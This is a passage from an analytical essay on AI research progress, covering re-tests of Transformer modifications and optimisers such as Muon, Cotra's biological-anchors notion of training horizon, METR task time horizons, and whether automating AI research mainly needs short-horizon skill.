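In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) did the same for the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. They rebuilt dozens of proposed changes in one codebase at Google, using models of about 223 million parameters, and most made no meaningful difference. Most of the changes that helped were small, made the model bigger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. This last group suggests that some techniques depend on details nobody wrote down. To rule out their own mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

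In *No Train No Gain* (2023), Kaddour, Key and colleagues examined methods meant to reduce the compute needed for training, and traced many of the claims to one error. Suppose a new method takes less time per step than the baseline, and researchers plan both runs for the same number of steps. The new method finishes first, and if they compare losses then, the baseline has not yet benefited from the fall in its learning rate. A baseline planned to finish at the same time would have done much better.

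Kaddour and colleagues gave every method the same time budget and a training schedule matched to it. Layer stacking, which trains a shallow network and then copies its layers to make a deeper one, scored 38.9 on a set of language tasks after 6 hours, compared with 34.2 for the baseline. After 24 hours it still scored 38.9, but the baseline had reached 39.5. A team that tested only 6-hour runs might have adopted a method that gives no benefit in 24-hour runs.

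Five years after Narang and colleagues' study, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated it with newer ideas and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They trained 19 modified versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, and each run took about 16 hours on eight chips. Only two modifications still showed an improvement after a correction for testing so many at once. One of them, HybridNorm, failed at 3 billion parameters, where training diverged with all three seeds between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Loss was a poor guide to some of the failures. Replacing the usual attention weights with a sigmoid function raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut average benchmark accuracy by 16 percentage points.

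Re-tests like these can also reject good ideas. Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used the baseline's hyperparameters for every variant, which favours the baseline. Hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information between layers, lowered accuracy by 2 points in the Tencent test and diverged at 3 billion parameters. Yet *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a leading open model that uses a modified version, mHC. QK-Norm gained half a point in the same test, which was not statistically significant after the correction. Its main benefit is that it stabilises training, and it rescued Marin's 32-billion-parameter run. Comparing scores between runs that all finish can't measure this benefit.

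### Optimisers and the case of Muon

The public record is fullest for optimisers, because a new one is easy to try and saving even 10% on a large run is worth a lot of money. AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, has been the standard for years. Researchers have published replacements that they claim train models 1.4 to 3 times as fast.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured speed-up as the amount of text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount the new optimiser used. Many earlier papers had taken their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. For a 100-million-parameter model, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW twice as fast, as large a gain as had been claimed for most of the new optimisers.

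The researchers tuned every optimiser separately, adjusting one hyperparameter at a time until no change helped. No optimiser was then more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. For the best ones, including Muon, the speed-up fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and benchmark scores no longer improved. A scaling law fitted to these runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Sophia, which its inventors had reported to be twice as fast, showed no significant advantage on models under half a billion parameters. The inventors had tuned AdamW properly, but their program didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate unusually low.

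Even careful comparisons can disagree. A study published at about the same time as Wen and colleagues' ranked the optimisers AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues think batch size is the main reason. The other study's most thorough tests used batches of 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, which suits optimisers that average over many steps.

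By then at least one company had committed to Muon. Jordan introduced it in late 2024 for the speedruns described earlier. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tested it on a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot had to add weight decay and rescale the updates to make Muon work at that scale. It then used Muon for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, less than a year after Jordan introduced the optimizer. toothacher17, a former employee writing under a pseudonym, says Moonshot trained K2 with Muon from start to finish, with no AdamW stage.

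Later results suggest that the training recipe was partly responsible for the predicted loss of advantage at 7 billion parameters. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each parameter matrix constant. Muon's speed-up at 1.2 billion parameters rose from about 10% to 20–30%. At 8 billion parameters, this version finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand rather than fully tuning them. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Muon matched or beat AdamW on models with 30 and 72 billion total parameters, and its advantage grew with the batch size.

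Whether Muon is faster also depends on what researchers measure. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports that Muon had the lower loss in all 20 paired comparisons when the amount of data was equal. But on the language models, AdamW was ahead when training time was equal, because the standard Muon code spent over half of that time on the optimiser step. These tests used small models and unoptimised code, but *Gram Newton-Schulz* reports that the compute needed for the step grows quickly with model size, and offers a faster way to perform it.

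The same pattern has reappeared in refinements of Muon. According to *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), about 90% of the reported gain from one new weight decay method disappears at small scale if the baseline is equally well tuned. The remaining gain seems to be real, and it grew from 10% to 21% of the gap seen with an untuned baseline as active parameters increased eightfold.

### How long adoption took

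The table gives approximate dates for six techniques. SwiGLU is a change to the function that each layer applies to its inputs.

| Technique | First claim | Fair comparison | Use in large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 2017 | 2021: helped | Models with over a trillion parameters in 2021; DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 |
| Layer stacking | 2019 | 2023: no gain after 24 hours | Little visible use |
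| SwiGLU | 2020 | 2021: helped | Llama 2 in 2023 |
| QK-Norm | 2020 | 2023: more stable training | Qwen3 in 2025 |
| Sophia | 2023 | 2023 and 2025: no clear gain | Little visible use |
| Muon | 2024 | 2025: 1.1 to 1.4 times as fast | Kimi K2 in 2025; DeepSeek-V4 in 2026 |

The successful techniques took between one year and about seven to reach widely used large models. Six examples chosen because they are well documented can't give a reliable average, but the differences between them make sense. Muon replaces one component of the training program, while mixture of experts requires engineers to send each token to the right chips and keep all the experts busy, so its adoption had to wait for better software.

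The scaling-law mistake may also have led researchers to underestimate mixture of experts. A 2022 study found that the benefit of adding experts shrinks as models grow, but it trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues had. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out that this could understate the benefit.

Once a few companies have shown that a technique works, others can follow quickly. Z.ai used Muon to train GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters according to PyTorch. NVIDIA's training software now supports Muon too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a variant of Muon that treats each part of the attention mechanism separately, and cites GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as further evidence that it works.

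### Why agreement takes so long

Weak baselines are the most common problem in the re-tests, and they are hard to avoid. Researchers know their own method best and spend more time tuning it. Tuning the baseline as thoroughly could double the work a paper takes and make its result less impressive.

Another problem is that researchers usually test changes one at a time. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured how much computation each of several well-known improvements saved in a small model. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but the improvements combined saved a factor of only 7.9. A technique can therefore beat an old baseline in a fair test and still add almost nothing to a modern training recipe.

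Unpublished failures can make a technique look better than it is. If many teams test the same useless technique, one of them may well see an improvement by luck, just as a single researcher might after trying many useless changes. If only that team publishes, readers don't see the failures, and other teams may waste time repeating the failed experiments.

The hardest cause of delay to remove is that a technique's benefit can depend on scale. Suppose the loss that training can remove falls as A / C^a with an old method and as B / C^b with a new one, where C is computation. To match the new method's loss at computation C, the old method needs more computation by a factor proportional to C^(b/a − 1). If b is 20% larger than a, this factor grows about 1.6 times with every tenfold increase in C. A new method that needs half as much computation as the old one at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then need about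 a thirteenth as much at 10²² FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that most past algorithmic progress came from techniques whose benefits grow with scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a factor of 100, even after adding estimates from the literature for better data, tokenisers and mixture of experts. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, at several sizes. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much computation as Transformers to reach a high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

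Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, their account gives a total factor of 3,360:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with Transformers;
- 3.7 from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' rule with Hoffmann and colleagues';
- about 2.6 from everything else.

On a logarithmic scale, the first two make up 88% of the total. If this is right, the many small improvements in the research literature contributed little, and the two that mattered most looked modest in small experiments.

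The forecast extrapolates across a factor of roughly 100,000 in compute, though, because the largest models had only 29 million parameters and would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train at 20 tokens per parameter. It also depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. The 2024 study had looked for changes in the scaling exponents and found that they contributed very little, but it relied on published results from many different models rather than controlled experiments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale and leaves testing that assumption to later work.

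*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation. Developers may have found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up and looking for such methods. With a fixed amount of computing power, they might have found more improvements that work at small scale. The historical data can't show which explanation is right, because computing power grew throughout the period.

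### Whether companies learn faster than the public record shows

Companies have strong reasons not to publish what works, so the public record could be well behind what they know. They have the means to learn faster, since final training runs make up only a minority of their research computing costs. They also avoid several of the problems that slow public research, because each company tests ideas against the recipe it uses, on its own data and code, and keeps a record of its failures.

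Muon is the clearest example of a company adopting a technique ahead of the public evidence. Moonshot had tested it on trillions of tokens months before Wen and colleagues published a tuned comparison, and used it to train K2 shortly before public evidence pointed to a shrinking advantage. The larger tests of 2026 mostly support that decision but don't prove it was right, because Moonshot did not train a second K2 with AdamW.

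McCandlish's statement that outsiders overestimated Claude's training computation is also indirect evidence that Anthropic has methods they don't know about or undervalue. Gundlach and colleagues' total falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Unpublished techniques might explain part of that gap, but so might better data or errors in either figure.

The scaling-law episode is evidence in the other direction. OpenAI, DeepMind, AI21, Microsoft and Nvidia all trained very large models on too little text. If any of them had privately known better in 2020 or 2021, it could have trained a better model for the same money. DeepMind found the mistake only after training Gopher, and then published the correction. The companies with the most computing power were apparently learning at about the same speed as everyone else then.

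They were also publishing much more than they do now, so the lag may have grown since. The spread of Muon shows that public ideas still matter to companies. It came from an open contest on small models, and at least three Chinese developers, which report their optimisers in detail, then adopted it for their main models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published too little about their recent training methods for outsiders to tell whether or when they adopted Muon.

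## Waiting time, token count and task length as measures of horizon

Researchers took more than a year to learn how much Muon helps, although many of the tests took only minutes. Such delays matter for forecasts of automated research because an AI system might have to learn from feedback that arrives just as late. Forecasters call the length of this feedback loop the *horizon*, but they use the word for several different quantities.

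### Horizon in the biological anchors forecast

The best-known forecast to give horizon a central role is by Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would make the economy grow about ten times as fast, as Cotra explained to Filan in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. The estimates based on the size of the human brain use the formula

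training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. People read about three or four words a second, so a subjective second of reading covers three or four words, regardless of how fast the chips are. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs.

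H is the *effective horizon length*, the number of subjective seconds in one example. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* defines it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model makes it better or worse. In next-word prediction, every word provides some evidence of whether the change helped. If a model has to run a company for a year before anyone can judge a change, one example takes a year of experience.

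Cotra's central estimates are 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the values in one of the report's worked examples, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ training examples. Training then takes about 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP for each subjective second of horizon, so a horizon a thousand times as long requires a thousand times as much compute.

| Range | Effective horizon length | Median horizon | Median training computation | Probability |
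|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |

The remaining 35% covers other comparisons, such as the computation in all animal brains during evolution, and the chance that every estimate is too low. The medians are rough, since multiplying the central values for the short range gives 2 × 10³² FLOP, 20 times Cotra's figure of 10³¹ FLOP, which came from combining whole probability distributions. Even the lower figure is 20,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, although better methods since 2020 should have reduced the requirement considerably.

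Cotra considered horizon the largest source of uncertainty. The main argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model may have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. Evolution selected animals for efficient learning over generations that lasted months or years, so it might take similarly long experience to tell which of two models learns better. Cotra also estimated the training compute for a smaller case, a model that learns new video games as quickly as people do. With 3 billion parameters and one-hour examples, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 later used.

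Several things can also shorten a horizon. People can reward early steps that they expect to help later, and a model can build a long chain of reasoning from short steps that it learned separately. The long-range part of a task may be easy to learn, or may matter little. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system had a horizon of about two minutes and still beat people, because its skill in quick fights made up for mediocre strategy.

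Most tasks mix short and long feedback loops, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a share q of the training examples has a one-second horizon, the same share of the remainder has a ten-second horizon, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2.

### Four quantities called "horizon"

| Measure | Definition | Unit |
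|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock delay | Calendar time between an action and the feedback on it | Hours or days |
| Token horizon | Text that a model processes between an action and the feedback on it | Tokens |
| Effective horizon length | Data that one informative training example takes | Subjective seconds |
| Task time horizon | Length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate | Hours of skilled human work |

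Faster chips can shorten the wall-clock delay without changing the token horizon. Effective horizon length also depends on noise, because judging a change takes several outcomes when luck strongly affects each one.

Task time horizon measures what a trained system can do, while the other three measures describe the feedback on its actions. METR gives AI systems tasks, estimates how long skilled people need for each, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) stresses that the horizon measures the human labour replaced, and that AI systems usually finish much faster. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5, since overtaken by later models, had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under 2 hours to over 20. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon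 results* (2026), most reasonable changes to the statistical method lower the recent 50% estimates but generally keep them within their wide intervals.

It is unclear what a task time horizon of several months would mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A system with a three-year horizon might be able to do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or without any, and the current tasks can't distinguish between the two.

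Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses METR's results to judge Cotra's ranges. It argues that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and that this rules out the short range. This argument treats task time horizon and effective horizon length as the same quantity. A model could learn almost entirely from next-token prediction, with feedback on every token, and still complete tasks that take people hours. Success on such tasks would be evidence that short-horizon training can achieve more than expected. A task time horizon of a few hours therefore doesn't count against the lowest estimates, although the absence of transformative AI so far does.

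### An agent that watches a 60-day run

Suppose an agent launches a 60-day training run and checks it every hour, reading and writing a total of 500 tokens per check. It makes 60 × 24 = 1,440 checks and uses 720,000 tokens. If the agent instead generates tokens continuously at 50 per second, it uses 60 × 86,400 × 50, or about 260 million tokens, over the same period.

Cotra counts GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens as about 100 billion subjective seconds, at three tokens per second. With this conversion, readers can compare the agent's experience with the ranges in the forecast.

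| | Hourly checks | Continuous thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock delay | 60 days | 60 days |
| Token horizon | 720,000 tokens | 260 million tokens |
| Subjective time | 2.8 days | 2.7 years |

If each training example takes only one such run, the agent that checks hourly falls in Cotra's medium range and the one that thinks continuously falls in the long range. For the same number of examples, the continuous agent takes 360 times as much computation to train. A person who spent a minute on each hourly check would work 24 hours in total, so the task is about three working days long on METR's scale, which counts working hours. An alarm that started the agent only when something went wrong could reduce all of these figures except the delay.

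A long wait therefore doesn't have to mean a long token horizon, but it does limit how many *episodes*, or complete attempts from first action to final feedback, a developer can collect. Running 1,000 episodes of 60 days one after another would take 164 years. The developer could run them at the same time, but each episode needs its own training run. If each run were the size of Olmo 3's main pretraining run, all 1,000 would take 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4.

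Training the agent would take far less compute than running the experiments. At 720,000 tokens per episode, the 1,000 episodes contain 720 million tokens, and training a 100-billion-parameter agent on them takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Cotra expected environments to take much less compute to run than agents, and therefore argued that an agent that acts only at the start of a long episode could have a short effective horizon. That makes sense for a simulated game, but in AI research the environment includes the experiment, which here takes more than two million times as much compute as training the agent on the result.

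Practising on overnight runs like the one in the earlier worked example would reduce the compute needed for the experiments to about 10²³ FLOP. The agent would learn what works in small runs, but would still need another way to learn when those results hold at larger scales.

### Cases where the horizon is harder to define

Much of the feedback from a final training run arrives before the run ends, which takes two or three months. The loss curve can reveal a serious fault within days if the developer has a good forecast to compare it with. Judging any single choice in the recipe takes much longer, because detecting a gain of one standard deviation takes 32 runs. If an agent worked for 2.8 subjective days on each run, the effective horizon length for that choice would be about 90 subjective days, although the token horizon of each run would still be 720,000 tokens.

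This calculation also assumes that the developer tries both options at full size, which rarely happens. Waiting longer or remembering more wouldn't give the agent feedback on a recipe that nobody trained.

The token horizon for choosing a research direction depends on whose tokens are counted. Suppose a model recommends a project, and 100 agents then spend 90 days on it, each processing 50 tokens a second. Together they process about 39 billion tokens before anyone knows whether the recommendation was good. If the recommending model reads only a 2,000-token report each day, its token horizon is 180,000 tokens. The wall-clock delay is 90 days in both cases.

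Developers could avoid the wait by asking experts to rate proposals immediately, one of Cotra's suggested methods for shortening horizons, but the model would then learn the experts' mistakes along with their knowledge. In 2021, for example, most experts would probably have approved a plan to train a very large model on 300 billion tokens, because the Chinchilla correction had not yet appeared. Expert ratings work better where experts have already seen how similar decisions turned out.

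Bugs can stay hidden even longer. The speedrun setting that had no effect went unnoticed for months, and contestants had done a lot of unrelated work by the time an agent found it. Counting every token processed in between would give a very large token horizon, but hardly any of those tokens would help explain the mistake. With a record of code changes, a researcher can trace the fault directly to the line that caused it.

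A good test can also remove most of the delay. The Yale students' check of a modified model takes seconds and catches some bugs that might otherwise spoil weeks of experiments. Once someone has found an unexpected bug, developers can turn it into an exercise by giving a model the faulty code and asking what is wrong. The first example takes months to appear, but developers can then reuse it with little further delay. This works less well for choosing a research direction, because the right choice one year may be wrong with the next year's chips and methods.

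### Measuring the effect of horizon in a toy task

Cotra's formula assumes that training data must grow in proportion to horizon. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) tested a simple version of this assumption at OpenAI in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. At each step, a model classified a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and immediately received a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one.

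Only the current guess affected the reward, but the researchers made the training method also credit each guess with later rewards. The weight on those rewards fell by a factor γ for every step of delay, where

γ = 1 − 2 / (h + 1)

and h is the horizon length in steps. At h = 1, γ is zero and each guess gets credit only for its own reward. At h = 256, γ is 0.992, so each guess also gets credit for hundreds of rewards it had nothing to do with. The digits and the correct answers stay the same, which isolates the difficulty of working out which action earned a reward.

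The irrelevant rewards add noise to the direction in which training moves the parameters. Hilton and colleagues derived the variance of that direction as approximately

variance = A + B × (h + 1/h − 2)

A is the noise inherent in the task, and B measures the noise from misplaced credit. The bracket is zero at h = 1 and grows almost in proportion to h for long horizons. Training can compensate for a doubling of the variance by averaging over twice as many samples, so the number of samples needed should also be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to h.

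The number of guesses needed to reach 99% accuracy rose almost linearly with the horizon h, though the fit was looser for short horizons and larger models. At the shortest horizons, the number fell as h rose, which the researchers attributed to poorly chosen settings.

The fixed amount matters most when the horizon is short. Suppose a task with horizon h needs 100 + h units of data. Increasing the horizon from 1 to 10 raises the requirement by only 9%, whereas under Cotra's formula it would rise tenfold. Increasing the horizon from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the requirement 9.2-fold, close to Cotra's prediction. Hilton and colleagues do not know whether any realistic task has a horizon long enough for the fixed part to become negligible.

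Their experiment also leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard. An agent's early actions usually change the situations it meets later, and it may have to explore for a long time before it earns any reward. In the digit task, each image was independent of the earlier guesses, and rewards came at every step. The result therefore does not show what happens when rewards are rare.

In the same study, a model playing one-on-one Dota 2 needed about 2,000 times as much training as a digit classifier of the same size to use computation efficiently. Longer feedback loops could explain some of this gap, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

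*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recorded behaviour without acting itself. Standard methods failed on complex long tasks even with a billion recorded steps and larger models, and the researchers identified horizon as the main obstacle. To address this, they shortened the horizon by combining rewards over several steps and dividing decisions into levels. A long horizon therefore seems to hinder some methods, so its effect depends on the method as well as the task.

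### Whether horizon multiplies the cost of training

Some critics object that deep learning results show no such multiplier. Researchers have fitted accurate scaling laws without a separate term for horizon. The critics argue that if horizon could change training costs by a factor of a million, ordinary experiments should have shown some sign of it.

The usual answer is that horizon is a property of the task, not the model. A scaling law for next-token prediction covers only one kind of feedback, so its constants include any effect of horizon, and researchers have to compare tasks to see that effect. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at a time, and its training text contained about 150 million passages of that length. Cotra's formula is therefore compatible with GPT-3 having some skill at tasks that span a whole passage.

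This answers the objection in principle, but it makes the formula harder to use, because a model can learn most of what a long task requires from other tasks with faster feedback. Epoch AI's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* contrasts balancing a pole, where feedback arrives in under a second, with running a company, where it can take years. Taken literally, the formula could imply that learning the second task takes up to 100 million times as much compute. But someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback within hours or days, and already knows how to read, calculate and talk to people.

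The same analysis tentatively concludes that horizon cannot give reliable estimates of training computation. Even leading laboratories have made mistakes measuring scaling laws, and nobody knows how to divide a long task into shorter ones and weigh each part. The analysis suggests treating training as a series of phases, each with its own horizon, but does not test this.

In *The scale problem in AI*, a commenter questions whether longer tasks must be harder. An agent can use extra time to correct errors, get help or try again. If an agent solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success. The extra attempts only help if the agent can recognise a success, which is much easier when the result is a program that must pass tests than when it is a claim about what will work in a frontier run.

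The forecast also depends on α, which it assumes to be 0.8. In a comment on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a post about the Chinchilla study, Hilton pointed out that the study's results imply an α of about 1. For a model 100,000 times as large as current ones, this raises the estimated computation tenfold.

Faster progress has moved the forecast date earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's assumptions implied that computation, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold. Making up for a horizon a thousand times as long would take 5.4 years at the slower rate and 2.9 years at the faster one. Astral Codex Ten therefore considers the error about algorithms more important than the choice of horizon. By 2022, Cotra had already moved the forecast's central date from about 2050 to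 2040.

The amount of training needed for AI research depends heavily on how many long episodes a model needs after pretraining. Suppose it first trains on 15 trillion tokens of text and then on episodes of 720,000 tokens, like the agent that checks a run every hour. If 10,000 episodes are enough, they add 7.2 billion tokens, or 0.05% of the pretraining text. Token horizon would then barely affect the training budget, although running 10,000 sixty-day experiments would still be very expensive. If a model with 100 billion parameters needs one episode per parameter, the episodes add 4,800 times as many tokens as pretraining, which would make the training far too large to be feasible.

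## The argument that automating AI research needs mainly short-horizon skill

Two years after publishing the biological anchors forecast, Cotra had come to think that the first transformative systems might need very little long-horizon training. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The first of several reasons Cotra listed was a lower bar for what counts as transformative.

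In 2020, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022, automating most of machine learning research and engineering seemed enough. If people would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, first building systems that make AI research ten times as fast would cut the remaining work to about one year. A model that does one kind of research can also be smaller than one that does every kind, and Cotra thought AI research was unusually easy to automate with short-horizon training.

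The shorter horizon greatly reduces the estimated computation needed for training. Cotra's original median horizon was several subjective hours, partly because of *meta-learning*, in which a model practises mastering complex new skills from scratch. If a person needs three hours to learn a typical skill, the horizon is about three hours, and training takes about 10,000 times as much computation as it would with a one-second horizon.

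By 2022, Cotra had seen little evidence that meta-learning was getting easier to train, but no longer thought the first transformative models would need it. Coding models that learn slowly and work on problems close to their training data might speed up AI research enough to be transformative, and the faster research could later produce systems that learn efficiently.

Cotra did not lay the argument out as a list, but it depends on four claims:

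- Speeding up AI research is enough for a transformative effect.
- AI research breaks into short steps with quick, measurable experiments.
- Small-scale results are a good guide to large-scale decisions.
- Short-horizon training can teach a model to do these steps, including choosing what to try next.

### Whether faster AI research is enough

Most jobs offer less data and slower feedback than programming. A system could be excellent at AI research and still be unable to run a factory, and with current methods it might need millions of recorded examples of each new job. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that automated researchers would first invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does, and that developers could then collect the necessary data in a few months.

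This answer is coherent, but it requires the automated researchers to make a major discovery. One commenter on Cotra's post accepted that machine learning has a clear-cut search space and that brute-force search would find improvements, but expected them to be small tweaks to network designs, loss functions and optimisers. The commenter thought that inventing a much more efficient learning algorithm would be more like research in other sciences.

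Small tweaks can add up, though. If each makes training 3% more efficient and their effects multiply, 78 of them would make it ten times as efficient. Real improvements overlap, and with as much overlap as Gundlach and colleagues measured, it would take about 116.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, for example, each record up to March 2026 made training about 4.6% faster on average. But contestants took many of the techniques directly from papers or software libraries. Other people had built up that stock of ideas over years, and a fast automated search could exhaust it.

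A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that current AI mostly speeds up the easy discoveries that each new level of computing power makes possible. On this view, a milestone that people would reach unaided in 2029 might come in 2028, but one that they would reach in 2035 would still come in 2034 or 2035. This is a serious worry if Gundlach and colleagues are right that two changes account for most past progress: the replacement of LSTMs with Transformers and the Chinchilla correction. The first was certainly a large change. The second is less discouraging, since short experiments would have been enough to find it.

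Automated researchers don't have to make major discoveries at first. In Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023), Cotra describes each generation of models gradually taking over more of the research, which helps people build the next generation sooner. Small improvements might then be enough to produce a model that can look for larger ones. This argument also assumes that a shortage of computing power doesn't stop the process first.

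### Which research tasks are easy to check

The strongest evidence that quick feedback can enable an AI system to complete a long project comes from software engineering. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes AI systems doing programming work that would take people months or years. These tasks were easy and cheap to verify and needed few new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026, the best public models had a 50% task time horizon of a month to several years on such work. This was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, while Greenblatt had expected only 4 times. The horizon at 90% success was probably much shorter.

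These systems do well because they can write tests and keep changing the program until it passes. A bad decision usually shows up as a failed test, so the system can correct it and continue. Easy checking also helps during training, because developers can reward correct solutions automatically.

Greenblatt's impression is that checking during the work matters more than checking during training. Performance seems to drop a lot when a system can't check its own work, even if its developers could check similar work during training. The further drop when the developers can't easily check the work either seems much smaller. A model trained on research tasks with good automatic grading might therefore still do poorly on a real project where it has to judge its own results.

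Greenblatt also cautions that most research at AI companies is not easy and cheap to verify. The table sorts some common kinds of work, mostly following his assessment.

| Research work | Easy and cheap to verify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of an experiment from a precise specification | Yes | Its output should match that of a slower, trusted version |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes | Tests can cover the intended behaviour |
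| Improving prompts against a good, cheap benchmark | Yes | Each attempt quickly gets a score |
| Running very small training experiments | Often | Checking is cheap, but useful ideas may be scarce |
| Building reinforcement learning environments | Unclear | Flaws are hard to spot, and it is uncertain how much they matter |
| Speeding up a full-size training run | Often not | Checks need expensive runs, and some changes affect what the model learns |
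| Choosing ideas and interpreting surprising results | No | Both require judgement |

Greenblatt tried the same general setup on both kinds of work. On two software projects that would each take a person 3 to 30 years, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research task, improving something already well optimised, it made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. It was poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and it spent a lot of time waiting for runs. This is one person's estimate from one difficult research task, but it fits the distinction between work that a system can easily check and work that needs judgement.

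Greenblatt thinks much current progress comes from fairly routine research, so AIs that are very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed it up a lot. People would still supply ideas and some direction, while the AIs did months of work on their own.

### Whether long projects are many short ones

Another commenter on Greenblatt's post doubts that these results show a horizon of months or years. The commenter proposes measuring the horizon by how long each person would need to spend on a project if many people worked on it in turn. To copy an existing program, for example, someone can pick a failed test, look at what the original program does, fix the fault and leave. By this measure, the horizon for the tasks Greenblatt describes might be only a few days or a week. The commenter therefore expects AI to do less well on projects that a large team couldn't complete if its members knew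 little about the whole.

Greenblatt largely agreed, but said a one-week horizon by this measure could be enough to speed up AI research considerably. Developers could use far more labour on a project than a human team would need, though he suggested limiting the comparison to about 100 times as much. The commenter accepted that even short horizons could have large effects, but with AI weaker at learning on the job and people closely involved for longer. This scenario is close to what Cotra imagined in 2022.

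Cotra (2026), in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, argues that longer tasks are generally easier to divide. Splitting an hour of debugging between several people would be hopeless, because each action depends on everything before it. A month-long software project has parts that different people can build, and a project of several person-years almost always does. Very few tasks seem to need a year of continuous thought, although a mathematician's work on a hard conjecture may be one.

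If this is right, agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on software projects of any size. Some would divide up the work and keep records, and others would do the pieces. Cotra doubts that this will work completely. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. That is about 330 working hours, about four times the agents' 80-hour limit, so agents that could do every piece might still be unable to divide up the project.

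Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* raises the related problem that tests of individual tasks can easily miss the high-level skills people use throughout a project, because those skills never appear as separate items on a to-do list.

AI research seems to include both kinds of work. The SmolLM3 team's 100-odd experiments could be divided between many people or agents, since the team usually changed one thing at a time. It is harder to divide the decisions about which changes to combine, when to investigate a surprising result, and when to stop testing and start the final run. These decisions depend on earlier results and on what else the team could do with its chips.

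### Whether long-horizon skill needs long-horizon practice

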